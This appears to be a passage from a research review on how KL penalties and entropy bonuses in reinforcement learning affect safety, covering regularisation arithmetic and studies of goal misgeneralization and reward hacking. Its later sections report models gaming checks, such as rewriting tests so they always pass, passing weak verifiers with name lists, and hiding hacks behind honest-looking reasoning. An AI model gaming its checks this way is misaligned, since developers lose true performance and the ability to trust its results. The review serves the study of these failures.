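A stronger penalty makes the robot more dangerous when the reward is right. At a beta of 10, a robot that faces ten separate choices of this kind has a 93% chance of choosing at least one fall. If the reward is wrong, a stronger penalty lowers the risk of a fall on each choice, but no beta brings it below the reference policy's own rate of 25%.

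Even the 25% depends on how the designers list the moves. If they split "step off the cliff" into "step off with the left foot" and "step off with the right foot", two of the five moves are fatal and the reference policy falls 40% of the time, even though the cliff is the same.

A designer who knows about the cliff can compensate by setting a larger penalty for falling. Keeping the risk at 1% requires a penalty for falling of about 3.5 times beta, or 0.35 when beta is 0.1 and 35 when beta is 10. Massiani and colleagues found the same pattern in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge. A high enough temperature outweighed any fixed penalty for falling, so the penalty had to grow with the temperature.

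### Text under a uniform reference

For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform reference policy gives each token a probability of one in 50,000, so a policy that always picks one particular token has a KL divergence of 10.8 nats from it. For a fixed 200-token answer, the divergence is 200 times as large, or about 2,164 nats, whether the answer is a kind reply or instructions for poisoning someone. Picking tokens uniformly at random gives a divergence of zero, but would give a large one if the reference policy imitated people.

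Suppose that instead of committing to one answer, a model picks evenly at each point among about 100 tokens that would continue the text sensibly, out of a vocabulary of 50,000. Its KL divergence from a uniform reference policy is then ln 500, or 6.2 nats, per token, and about 1,243 nats over 200 tokens. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a beta of 0.05, the best policy can be at most 20 nats from the reference policy, so it writes noise. This is safe in a way, because readable harmful answers become extremely rare, but so do readable helpful ones. Beta would have to fall below about 0.0008 before the reward for coherent writing could outweigh the penalty, and the penalty would still not favor helpful answers.

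If anything, a uniform reference policy favours shorter outputs. The penalty is 54 nats for a destructive five-token command and 2,164 nats for a careful 200-token script. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) calls regularising towards a uniform policy a "less obvious" choice when there are many possible actions, and language models have an enormous number.

Experiments with entropy bonuses support the arithmetic, although they start from trained models and use small coefficients. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model on competition mathematics and on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. On Countdown with a limit of 512 tokens, ordinary training reached 64.1% accuracy. Adding an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 64.1 percentage points, to almost zero. Smaller bonuses helped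 when answers had to be short, but on mathematics every coefficient tested hurt performance once the limit reached 4,096 tokens.

Even with a coefficient of 0.01, an entropy bonus can exceed the task reward when it accumulates over an answer. The model has about 150,000 tokens to choose from, so uniformly random choice has an entropy of 11.9 nats per token. If the bonus were simply added to the reward, 512 random tokens would receive 61 units, while a correct answer might receive one. Huang and colleagues also point out that small errors compound. If 0.1% of the probability at each token goes to invalid tokens, a 1,000-token argument has a 37% chance of containing none, and an 8,192-token argument has a 0.03% chance. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training with a plain entropy bonus left the distribution over a model's first token nearly uniform,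 with many meaningless tokens among the most likely.

Huang and colleagues address this by encouraging variety only among tokens to which the model already assigns high probability, such as its top two. This method outperformed both ordinary training and the ordinary entropy bonus on mathematics, Countdown and a preference task. The randomness is useful here because a trained model's probabilities determine where it is allowed.

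### What entropy regularisation does secure

Entropy regularisation remains popular in control for good reasons. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits it with keeping a policy from collapsing into one fixed behaviour, improving exploration and making the policy more robust to perturbations. An agent that commits early to a mediocre route may never find a better one. In an example from *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025), the goal lies behind a wall. SAC, which maximises entropy, finds its way around the wall, while PPO, a common algorithm that serves as the comparison without entropy maximisation, gets stuck.

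Exploration can be dangerous outside a simulator. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Bayesian Controller Fusion* that completely random actions at the start of training can damage a robot and its surroundings. They say that KL-regularised training in general offers limited safety guarantees while the agent is learning.

The evidence for robustness is stronger. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The agent trained without an entropy term always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, some of which still reached the goal. In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both agents could still insert the peg after small shifts, only the maximum-entropy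 agent could after shifts of 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither could after larger ones.

They also prove two theorems, one about changes to the reward and one about changes to the environment.

#### Changes to the reward

An agent that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is maximising its reward in the worst case that a certain adversary can create. This adversary can lower the reward for each action by an amount d(a), with a negative d(a) raising it, provided that the average of exp(d(a)/beta) under the reference policy does not exceed 1. The two objectives match because the most the adversary can take from a policy's average reward is exactly beta × KL(new, reference). *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends this kind of result to KL penalties in general, with the entropy bonus as a special case.

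But the adversary can lower the reward for one action only if it raises the reward for others. With four actions, a uniform reference policy and a beta of 1, lowering one reward by 1 requires raising each of the others by about 0.85. Designers' mistakes need not include such offsetting changes. Suppose the reward for stepping off the cliff is 1 when it should be -1, and the rewards for the other three moves are right. Correcting this mistake would lower one reward and leave the others unchanged, which the adversary can't do at any beta.

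Giving the adversary a larger budget lets the theorem cover the mistake, but it lowers the guaranteed reward by the same amount. At a beta of 1, the budget has to be 0.95, and the theorem then guarantees an average true reward of at least −0.60. A robot that moves at random gets −0.25, so the guarantee holds but is useless here.

#### Changes to the environment

The second theorem covers changes such as a new obstacle or a different mass, but has stricter conditions. The intended reward must be positive, and the agent must train on a pessimistic version of it, which uses the reward's logarithm and adds a term for how unpredictable the next situation is. Eysenbach and Levine state that maximum-entropy training is not robust for the reward it actually trains on. Beta must also be fairly large, because the guaranteed range of disturbances grows with the policy's entropy. In their tests, only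 the agent with the largest entropy coefficient handled the larger sudden shoves to the puck.

Much of the caution here comes from the logarithm. If a safe step earns 1 and a disastrous one earns 0.001, the logarithms are 0 and −6.9, so the pessimistic reward already penalizes disaster heavily.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that no entropy bonus can solve this kind of problem in general. If every action in every situation earns the same reward, changing the environment can't change the total, so an exact correction for the worst environment must be zero. An entropy bonus doesn't depend on the reward, so it isn't zero in this case. The same argument applies to a KL penalty towards any fixed reference policy. They also prove that, for any beta above zero, there are tasks where entropy regularisation worsens the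 average of the worst outcomes by an arbitrarily large amount.

Ashlag and colleagues' experiments are consistent with a narrower benefit. An ordinary entropy bonus helped a simulated agent cope with small obstacles scattered across a grid. When the obstacle was a large wall, it did much worse than a bonus for spreading visits over many places. It could also fail badly on a pushing task with an obstacle, which seems to conflict with Eysenbach and Levine's result. The strength of the bonus may explain the difference, since Ashlag and colleagues allowed only coefficients that reduced normal performance by less than 5%.

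### Is the robustness a counterexample?

A uniform reference policy contains no information about safety, so any safety gained by staying close to it seems to come from the penalty itself. The best candidate for such a gain is a second version of Massiani and colleagues' grid world, in which a fence makes falling impossible. Next to the fence the agent has three moves instead of four, so its entropy there is at most ln 3 (1.10), compared with ln 4 (1.39) elsewhere, and it collects more entropy by staying away. As the temperature rises, its most likely path moves further from the edge, even though that path takes longer to reach the goal.

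The effect also appears in continuous control. Massiani and colleagues rewarded a simulated pendulum for leaning towards an angle from which it couldn't recover, and penalized it heavily for toppling. Policies trained at higher temperatures kept the pendulum closer to upright and tolerated more noise. The tests used each policy's most likely action, without the randomness that the entropy bonus adds. On a hopping robot, higher temperatures also produced agents that stood still.

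This is a real safety benefit, and the claim that a KL penalty adds no safety of its own is too strong if it denies that benefit. But in each case the designers had already identified the failure and either put a fence around it or attached a heavy penalty to it. Without either, the four-move robot steps off the cliff a quarter of the time.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) comes closer to testing a mistaken reward. The researchers trained SAC to swing up a pendulum using an altered reward that favoured the starting positions, then scored it on the true reward. Some entropy gave better results than none, but too much gave worse results. However, the altered reward was still highest at the correct, upright position, so the mistake made the goal less distinct but didn't replace it with a harmful one.

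Eysenbach and Levine's *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that maximum-entropy training can produce the most robust policy for any set of possible rewards, if it trains on the right reward. That reward is the logarithm of the robust policy's own action probabilities, so someone has to find that policy before they can construct the reward.

Even with a correct reward, the entropy bonus can lead an agent towards failure. Zhang and colleagues construct a task in which one route leads to a state where a tenth of the possible actions earn 1 and the rest earn −20. The other route always ends at −1. An agent that takes the first route and acts precisely earns 2 more than it would on the second. But confining its choice to a tenth of the range lowers entropy by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. At a beta of 1, this outweighs the extra reward, so the route that always fails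 scores higher under the objective. SAC learned to take that route, and PPO didn't. Zhang and colleagues also prove that extending any task with continuous actions in this way can make the maximum-entropy policy do as badly as the original task's worst policy, without changing the value of the true best policy.

The same thing happened in more realistic simulations. When a fast vehicle began to leave its path, SAC steered it further off, because many actions were about equally good once it was lost. PPO braked and steered back. Zhang and colleagues then modified SAC to ignore the bonus wherever it distorted an action's estimated value too much, and the modified agent mostly corrected the error.

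## What passes through when the reference policy was trained by reinforcement learning?

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has strong habits, unlike a random policy. Some are skills, and others may be flaws that happened to earn reward. If developers freeze such a policy and use it as the reference for further training, the KL penalty discourages the new policy from dropping any of these habits, including the flaws.

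Take the earlier choice between an honest method and a shortcut, but suppose the reference policy has learned to take the shortcut 99% of the time. Always taking it now has a divergence of 0.01 nats, and always working honestly has one of 4.61 nats. The formula for the best policy then gives these rates of taking the shortcut:

| Beta | Check still accepts the shortcut | Developers have fixed the check |
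|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 99% | about 0 |

As long as the check accepts both methods, no value of beta changes how often the policy takes the shortcut. Even after the developers fix the check, a strong penalty preserves most of the shortcut-taking. Reinforcement learning can also make a policy take the shortcut far more consistently than 99% of the time. If the reference policy worked honestly only once in a billion attempts, the best policy would still take the shortcut two-thirds of the time at a beta of 0.05, even with a perfect check.

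Better regularisation can't solve this in general. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that no method that uses only the check's verdicts and the policy can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Suppose the check accepts two answers, one correct and one a hack. The training record would be the same if their roles were swapped, so a method that suppresses the hack in one case would suppress the correct answer in the other.

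### A wrong goal in the reference policy

Flaws of this kind can arise even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 units for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents, which had learned to go right, generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

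In a further test, the agent could pass through the end wall. It ran through and kept going all 114 times it got there, so it wasn't trying to reach the wall either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same failure in a replication.

Langosco and colleagues did not study what happens when such an agent serves as a reference policy, so what follows is an inference. On the original levels, going right and going for the coin produce the same moves, so a KL penalty measured there can't distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that only goes right. On levels where the coin has been moved, the two agents behave differently, and the penalty favours the one that ignores the coin. Suppose fetching the coin takes 20 moves that the reference policy would make 1% of the time. Those moves add 92 nats to the KL divergence. At a beta of 0.05 the penalty is 4.6 units of reward, so the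 coin is still worth fetching, but at a beta of 0.5 it is 46 units and the agent does better to run past.

More varied training greatly reduces the problem. In the original experiment, it was enough to place the coin at random in 2% of training levels. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent learned the right goal by continuing to train on levels with moved coins, without any reward there. Both remedies change the agent's behaviour on levels with moved coins, and a KL penalty towards the original agent would resist that change.

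### Do hacks keep their share?

The formula predicts that hacks keep the same share of accepted answers they had under the reference policy. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li and colleagues tested this on a model small enough that they could compute the probability of every possible answer.

The task was to multiply two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and the possible answers were the 100 two-digit strings. The model was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. For each prompt, the check accepted the correct product and one wrong string, which counted as a hack. The model was first trained with supervised learning on a target distribution that gave 3% of its probability to these hacks. It then answered correctly 44% of the time, and hacks made up 12.8% of accepted answers, averaged over prompts.

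As predicted, the hack share at the exact optimum under a KL penalty stayed within a hundred-millionth of its starting value at every beta from 0.05 to 2.

The main training runs used gradient steps and no KL penalty. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts accepted the same wrong string, while every prompt still accepted exactly one. At one extreme, each prompt had its own wrong string. At the other, all 64 accepted the same one. Ten runs of each gave these averages:

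| Prompts accepting each wrong string | Hack share after training | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 (standard error 0.005) | 97.4% |
| 64 | 0.160 (standard error 0.050) | 84.0% |

Training clearly reduced hacking in the first case. In the second, the average ended above 0.128, but by less than its standard error, and five of the ten runs ended below the starting share. One run reached 0.56 and raised the average.

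Amplification was clearer in other training settings. When all prompts accepted the same string and the learning rate was three times higher, the hack share rose by 0.60, and it rose in all ten runs. The share rose by 0.66 under GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and scores each one against the others. Under plain gradient descent, essentially all accepted answers were hacks by the end, and true accuracy fell to zero.

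Whether hacking rises or falls also depends on the learning rate. At the two highest learning rates with the main optimiser, hacking increased even when each prompt accepted its own wrong string. The more reliable finding is that, at every learning rate where training converged, hacking ended higher when all prompts accepted the same wrong string than when each accepted its own.

### Why shared parameters change the result

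The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose the check accepts "47" as the answer to 3 × 4. Rewarding that answer also makes "47" more likely for 6 × 8. If the check rejects "47" for 6 × 8, training on that prompt makes it less likely again on every prompt, including 3 × 4.

These pushes have different sizes. Training compares each answer's reward with the average reward, which is the pass rate V. A prompt that accepts "47" pushes it up in proportion to 1 − V, and a prompt that rejects it pushes it down in proportion to V. Let s be the fraction of the model's total probability on "47" that lies on prompts accepting it. If an update on one prompt affects all the others equally, the net push is proportional to

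**s × (1 − V) − (1 − s) × V = s − V**

So the wrong answer tends to become more likely while s is greater than the pass rate, and less likely once the pass rate is higher. If every prompt accepts the string, s is 1 and training never pushes the string's probability down. If few prompts accept it, s is usually small and the string becomes less likely as the model improves. Other prompts do little to reinforce correct answers, since most products are different.

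The derivation doesn't account for updates transferring unequally between prompts. Li and colleagues found that the effects it omits were about as large as the ones it includes. A fuller version of the calculation correctly predicted the direction of the cross-prompt effect in about 70% of the individual cases they examined.

The evidence that sharing the network is responsible is stronger. Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the same network and trained each copy separately. This removed the dependence on how many prompts accepted a string. When every prompt accepted the same string, the separate copies reduced the hack share by 0.09 and kept 96% accuracy.

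The trained policy therefore does not always inherit everything from the reference policy, although the penalty pulls it in that direction. When each prompt had its own wrong string, training without a penalty removed most of the hacking. Raising beta to 0.3 brought the hack share back to the starting model's level and cut true accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Li and colleagues' starting model learned its hacks from supervised examples, not reinforcement learning. The formula holds regardless of where the hacks came from, but a policy that discovered its hacks through reinforcement learning may represent them differently, and the effects of sharing could differ.

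The experiments also suggest that fixing an error shared by all prompts helps more than fixing errors particular to each. Li and colleagues trained a model using a check that accepted two wrong strings per prompt, one shared by all prompts and one particular to each. Making the check reject the shared string led to 98.7% true accuracy after training, compared with 90.9% for rejecting all the particular ones, although both repairs removed the same number of errors. At the higher learning rate, the gap was 38 percentage points.

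### Inherited or amplified?

Research on larger language models has produced two accounts of hacking that seem to conflict. One is that hacks come from the starting model and training adds little, and the other is that training amplifies them.

#### Evidence for inheritance

The most careful evidence for inheritance comes from *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026). Zhang trained small coding models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 250 Python tasks without a KL penalty. One group of runs was rewarded for passing each task's original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about a hundred tests per task. Many wrong programs pass the original tests every time, so training repeatedly rewards the same mistakes.

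In the main model, about 15% of rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, and that share was nearly the same after 400 training steps as at the start. Just under half of these programs were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faults in the extra tests. Sixteen samples per task from the model before training predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs. For 9 of the 11 most persistent kinds of error, the same wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' accepted wrong programs as among the trained models'. New 800-step runs in two other model families showed no growth either, though in one of them the test could easily have missed a moderate rise.

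Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found training robust to a different kind of error, random flips in the check's verdicts. With 5% of correct programs rejected, raising the share of wrong programs accepted from 5% to 50% lowered the peak score only from 0.892 to 0.878. These are mostly single runs. Random errors also average out, because they don't consistently reward any particular wrong answer, so this result is weak evidence about a hack that works every time.

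#### Evidence for amplification

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and two files, one for the solution and one containing the test. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that it always passed. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 successful answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. About 1.2% of these answers were hacks, which o4-mini had produced without being asked to.

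The fine-tuned models rarely hacked before reinforcement learning. After it, one 7-billion-parameter model hacked on 96% of problems. Without the fine-tuning stage, only two of eight models learned to hack. Removing the hacks from the fine-tuning data kept the hacking rate near zero during the same reinforcement learning. But one 8-billion-parameter Llama model did not learn to hack even after training on the data that contained hacks.

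In some models, honest success fell during training, which is evidence against inheritance. Under the formula, weakening the penalty makes every accepted answer to a prompt more likely by the same factor, so honest success should never fall. The rise in hacking from about 1% to 96% is weaker evidence, because a rare hack can take over a hard task even if its odds relative to honest solutions don't change.

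In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the check used in training. Their models had to find a rule that explains which trains go east, such as "trains with a red car". A weak check tested only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name. A stronger check renamed the trains first, which made such lists fail. The researchers trained two identical models, one on each check. The model trained on the weak check developed a gap between its scores on the two checks that grew from midway through training, while the other model's gap stayed near zero.

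*Verifier Errors in RLVR* gives a reason why hacking might reinforce itself. Hacks contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so training pushes the policy towards hacks more strongly as that share grows, other things being equal. By this argument, a policy that already hacks often is a worse starting point than one that rarely does.

#### Does a penalty stop the growth?

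Zhang's runs had no KL penalty, and Khalifa and colleagues don't report the strength of any penalty in theirs. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) varied the penalty's strength in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They told four models how to hack a set of coding tasks, asked them not to, and trained them with the penalty coefficient, beta, set to 0, 0.005 and 0.02. All four learned to hack under most of these settings.

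These penalties are weak, so the result doesn't show that a strong one would fail. The researchers also noticed that with the higher penalty, models more often worked on the problem honestly in their written reasoning and then hacked anyway. A KL penalty could plausibly cause this, because it penalizes every unusual token of reasoning but penalizes an unusual decision only once. If so, the penalty would make hacks harder to spot. The researchers present the link between the penalty and this pattern as tentative.

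#### Can both accounts be right?

Li and colleagues suggest that the two accounts describe different kinds of hack:

| Work | What the check wrongly accepts | Where it works | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Particular wrong programs | Particular tasks | No growth detected |
| Khalifa and colleagues | A rewritten test | Every task | Strong growth in most larger models |
| Helff and colleagues | A list in place of a rule | Every task | Growing gap |

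The pattern fits their small experiment, in which a wrong answer accepted everywhere did better than one accepted in a single place. They offered it as a hypothesis and applied it only to the first two of these studies. The relevant quantity is the share of a hack's probability that falls on prompts that accept it, and nobody had measured this in either setting. The studies also differ in model size, task and training data, any of which might explain the results.

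Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers count hacks. Many report them as a share of accepted answers pooled across all prompts. This pooled share can rise even if the share on each prompt stays fixed, because training raises the pass rate most on hard prompts, where hacks are often more common. In Li and colleagues' setting, this effect alone added 0.057 to the pooled share.

### Passing on skills

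Inheriting the reference policy's habits is useful when those habits are good. In robotics, researchers often want an agent that can already walk to keep its gait while it learns where to go. Distral, a method introduced by Teh and colleagues in 2017, trains a separate policy for each of several tasks and keeps them all close to one shared reference policy. The shared policy in turn learns from the task policies by distillation, which trains it to reproduce their behaviour.

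*Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* derives the best shared policy, which is an average of the task policies, each weighted by the probability that its task is the current one, given what has happened so far. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, one that requires turning left at a junction and one that requires turning right. Both task policies walk the same way, so the shared policy does too, and walking adds nothing to the divergence. At the junction, the shared policy turns each way half the time, so choosing the correct turn adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

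The agent therefore gets its movement skills with almost no KL penalty and is penalised only for decisions specific to its task. The paper reports that such reference policies can speed up learning in simulated control, partly by narrowing the range of behaviour an agent has to search.

The same averaging applies to flaws. If ten equally likely task policies face the same situation and only one has a bad habit there, the shared policy shows that habit 10% of the time. If all ten have it, the shared policy always shows it. Averaging over tasks therefore dilutes flaws unless they are shared by every task policy. A hack that works on every task is more likely to be shared in this way.

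Designers can also limit what the reference policy observes. If it could see everything the agent sees, the best reference policy would be a copy of the agent's policy, and the penalty would do nothing. A reference policy that sees only the robot's joints can learn how to walk but not which target to walk to. This may help keep a skill while discarding a goal, but whether it does depends on the goal. Hiding the coin from the CoinRun agent would not remove its habit of going right, which doesn't depend on seeing the coin.

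Distillation from a teacher trained by reinforcement learning passes on the same mixture of skills and flaws. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, the students learned to hack as well as to solve puzzles. The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model almost always hacked by rewriting the test, as o4-mini sometimes had. A 3-billion-parameter model that discovered hacking on its own instead changed the puzzle's target number.

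### Hidden traits

Filtering out visible hacks worked in that experiment, but some traits can pass through data that shows no sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The trait generally did not transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

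A model trained under a KL penalty usually starts as a copy of its reference policy, so the two share a base model and the trained model starts with all of the reference policy's hidden traits. The concern is that if further training weakens such a trait, a penalty measured on unrelated prompts might help restore it. This is an extrapolation, because the students in these experiments imitated their teacher's outputs and weren't earning a reward under a penalty.

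## What is left of the guarantee when the reference policy is updated during training?

A frozen reference policy holds back improvement as well as harm, so some developers replace it during training with a recent version of the policy they are training. A moving reference limits how far the policy can change between replacements, but not the total change, which can keep growing for as long as training continues.

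### Two kinds of closeness

Reinforcement learning algorithms use KL divergence for two purposes that are easy to confuse. They use it to keep a policy close to a fixed starting point, as the penalties discussed so far do, and to keep each updated policy close to the previous one. In the second use, researchers call the set of policies an update is allowed to reach a trust region. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists REPS, TRPO and PPO among the trust-region methods and says their purpose is stable improvement.

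An algorithm needs a trust region because it estimates which answers are good from a batch that an earlier version of the policy generated, and those estimates become unreliable once the policy behaves very differently. PPO clips the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, which removes the incentive to push the ratio above 1 + ε or below 1 − ε. With ε at 0.2, the objective doesn't reward raising an action's probability from 10% to more than 12% during the current batch. But PPO measures the next batch's changes from 12%, so after ten batches the probability can reach 62%.

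Many training runs keep the policy close to both a recent version of itself and a fixed base model. The GRPO objective in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) clips against the policy that generated the batch and also subtracts a KL penalty towards the fixed base model. Developers who drop the penalty usually keep the clipping, which still limits each update.

### What do repeated resets add up to?

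Suppose developers train a policy to the optimum of the penalised objective, make the result the new reference policy, and train again with the same reward and the same beta. The first round multiplies each outcome's starting probability by exp(r(y)/beta). The second round multiplies the result by the same factor, and so on. After k rounds,

**policy after k rounds(y) = start(y) × exp( k × r(y)/beta ) / Z**

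where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. This is also the best policy for a single round with a penalty of strength beta/k, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ten rounds at a beta of 0.5 therefore end where one round at 0.05 would.

The earlier policy that takes a shortcut 1% of the time shows how this happens. The shortcut earns one extra unit of reward, and beta is 0.5:

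| Round | Rate of taking the shortcut | KL from the previous policy | KL from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 nats | 0.08 nats |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 nats | 0.99 nats |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 nats | 3.20 nats |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 nats | 4.32 nats |
| 5 | 99.6% | 0.02 nats | 4.56 nats |

The KL divergences of the five steps add up to less than 1 nat, but the final policy's divergence from the starting policy is 4.56 nats. The penalties for the five steps total about 0.49 units of reward, which is less than the policy gains by taking the shortcut. A penalty measured from the starting policy would be 2.28 units, which is more than it gains.

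After k rounds of updating the reference policy, the cap on how much likelier an outcome can become rises from exp(1/beta) to exp(k/beta). Beta now determines how quickly the policy approaches the highest-reward outcomes, and with enough rounds it reaches them at any beta. Developers can still limit how far the policy moves from the original reference by stopping early.

Outcomes that were impossible under the original reference policy stay impossible, and equally rewarded outcomes keep their original odds relative to each other, just as in a single round. In a real network, shared parameters can shift those odds, as Li and colleagues found. A fixed reference policy keeps pulling the odds back towards their original values, whereas updating the reference makes the shifted odds the new baseline.

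Updating the reference policy during training loosens the tie to the original policy, which can help if the original was bad. If the original policy takes a shortcut 99% of the time and developers have since fixed the check that rewarded it, one round of training at a beta of 0.5 leaves most of that behavior in place, while ten rounds, with the reference updated after each, remove nearly all of it.

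### Small steps over a long distance

The robotics paper *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with simpler arithmetic. A policy picks a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and each update shifts the mean by v in the same direction. The KL divergence between two such curves is half the squared distance between their means, so each update moves the policy v²/2 nats from the previous version. After K updates the mean has moved by K × v, so the divergence from the original policy is K² × v²/2.

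With v at 0.5, each update adds 0.125 nats, so 20 updates add up to 2.5 nats. But the mean has moved by 10, and the policy is 50 nats from where it began. The chance of picking a number above 9 has risen from about one in ten billion billion to 84%. If the policy had been limited to 2.5 nats from its starting point, the mean could have moved by only 2.2, and that chance would still be below one in a hundred billion.

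The divergence grows this fast only because every update points in the same direction. Twenty steps of the same size in independent random directions would leave the policy, on average, 2.5 nats from the start. A reward error is worrying because it can push the policy in the same direction at every update. Lu and colleagues caution that the example illustrates local and global limits in general, and that PPO's clipping does not guarantee steps of any particular KL size.

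Distance from a fixed starting point mattered in practice in one robotics study. A small network was trained to choose the random noise that a frozen, pretrained robot model turns into movements. The pretrained model expects noise from a standard bell curve. On real robots, noise far from that curve was associated with unsafe motions and emergency stops. In one simulated setting, removing a hard cap on the noise cut the best success rate of a soft actor-critic version from 93.4% to 32.0%. Even a cap doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid collisions, because the same small change in noise could produce a small or a large change in movement.

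### How developers schedule resets

Two published training recipes for reasoning models replace the reference policy in different ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) is a report by the chip company NVIDIA on training a small model for a long time:

| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | NVIDIA's model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Pretrained base model | Small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
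| Penalty coefficient | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| When the reference changes | Every 400 steps | When validation scores fall or stall |
| Length of training | 10,400 steps | Eight successive runs |

DeepSeek's schedule has 26 rounds. If every round reached its optimum, the final policy would match the result of a single round with a beta of about 0.00004. The resets hardly matter for the worst case, though, because the penalty is already so weak in the first round. At that round's beta of 0.001, one extra unit of reward offsets the penalty on 1,000 nats of KL divergence.

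The DeepSeek team skipped supervised fine-tuning for R1-Zero because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit exploration. Accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The KL penalty evidently did not prevent these problems. Without a comparison run that kept the original reference policy, we can't tell whether resetting it contributed to them.

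For the later R1 model, the team kept the same reset schedule in the first reinforcement learning stage. To restore readability, they first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning, then rewarded it for staying in the target language, which slightly lowered performance. Clipping was also very loose in this stage. With ε at 10, a probability could rise elevenfold before clipping applied. In the next stage, they used learned preference rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking. When a KL penalty limits only how fast the policy changes, a short training run is one of the few remaining ways to limit how far it moves in total.

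NVIDIA's developers reset the reference in a method called ProRL because the KL term increasingly dominated the objective and the policy's updates shrank. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), training against a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps. When the developers extended their first run without a reset, the model's score on a coding benchmark dropped sharply. With resets, the final model beat its starting model by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

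Those gains can't be attributed to the resets alone, because each reset also cleared the optimiser's memory of past updates, and the developers used the interruptions to add training data and change the reward. The penalty also didn't prevent every breakdown. The third run ended when the model began repeating its answers without stopping, and the developers dealt with this by penalising unfinished answers in the reward.

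Even with complete training, the formula for k rounds would fit these recipes only loosely, because both teams add an estimate of the KL divergence directly to the training loss. Shah and colleagues show that this common method doesn't give the gradient of the intended penalty. Its average gradient at each token is that of the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(reference, new), which mainly penalises giving up tokens the reference policy uses.

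### Keeping the starting policy in the penalty

A penalty can refer to the starting policy and the current one at once. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, propose subtracting

**beta × ( α × KL(new, start) + (1 − α) × KL(new, current) )**

where α is a number between 0 and 1. They prove that this equals a single KL penalty towards a blended reference policy, whose probabilities are proportional to start(y)^α × current(y)^(1 − α). With α at 1 the reference is fixed, and with α at 0 it moves freely.

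Repeating the earlier calculation with this blend shows that, if beta and the reward stay the same, the policy no longer drifts indefinitely but settles at the optimum for a fixed penalty of strength α × beta. With a beta of 0.5 and an α of 0.1, the policy at first moves as if beta were 0.5, then over many rounds approaches the policy for a fixed beta of 0.05. Any α above zero therefore preserves some limit on the total distance, though a small α makes that limit loose.

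He, Qu and colleagues had a different aim, which was to let the policy reach good answers that ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty may exclude. They argue that ordinary PPO confines the policy to the overlap between a region around the starting policy and a region around the current one, and that this overlap shrinks as training proceeds. The combined penalty is meant to let the policy move outside that overlap. In a test of helpfulness, a judge model preferred the answers of PPO with the combined penalty to the starting model's 88.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for ordinary PPO. Keeping the clipping as well raised the figure to 90.4%. These results support using the method to improve helpfulness, but the experiment didn't test whether the remaining tie to the starting policy prevents harm.

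### Can resets reduce reward hacking?

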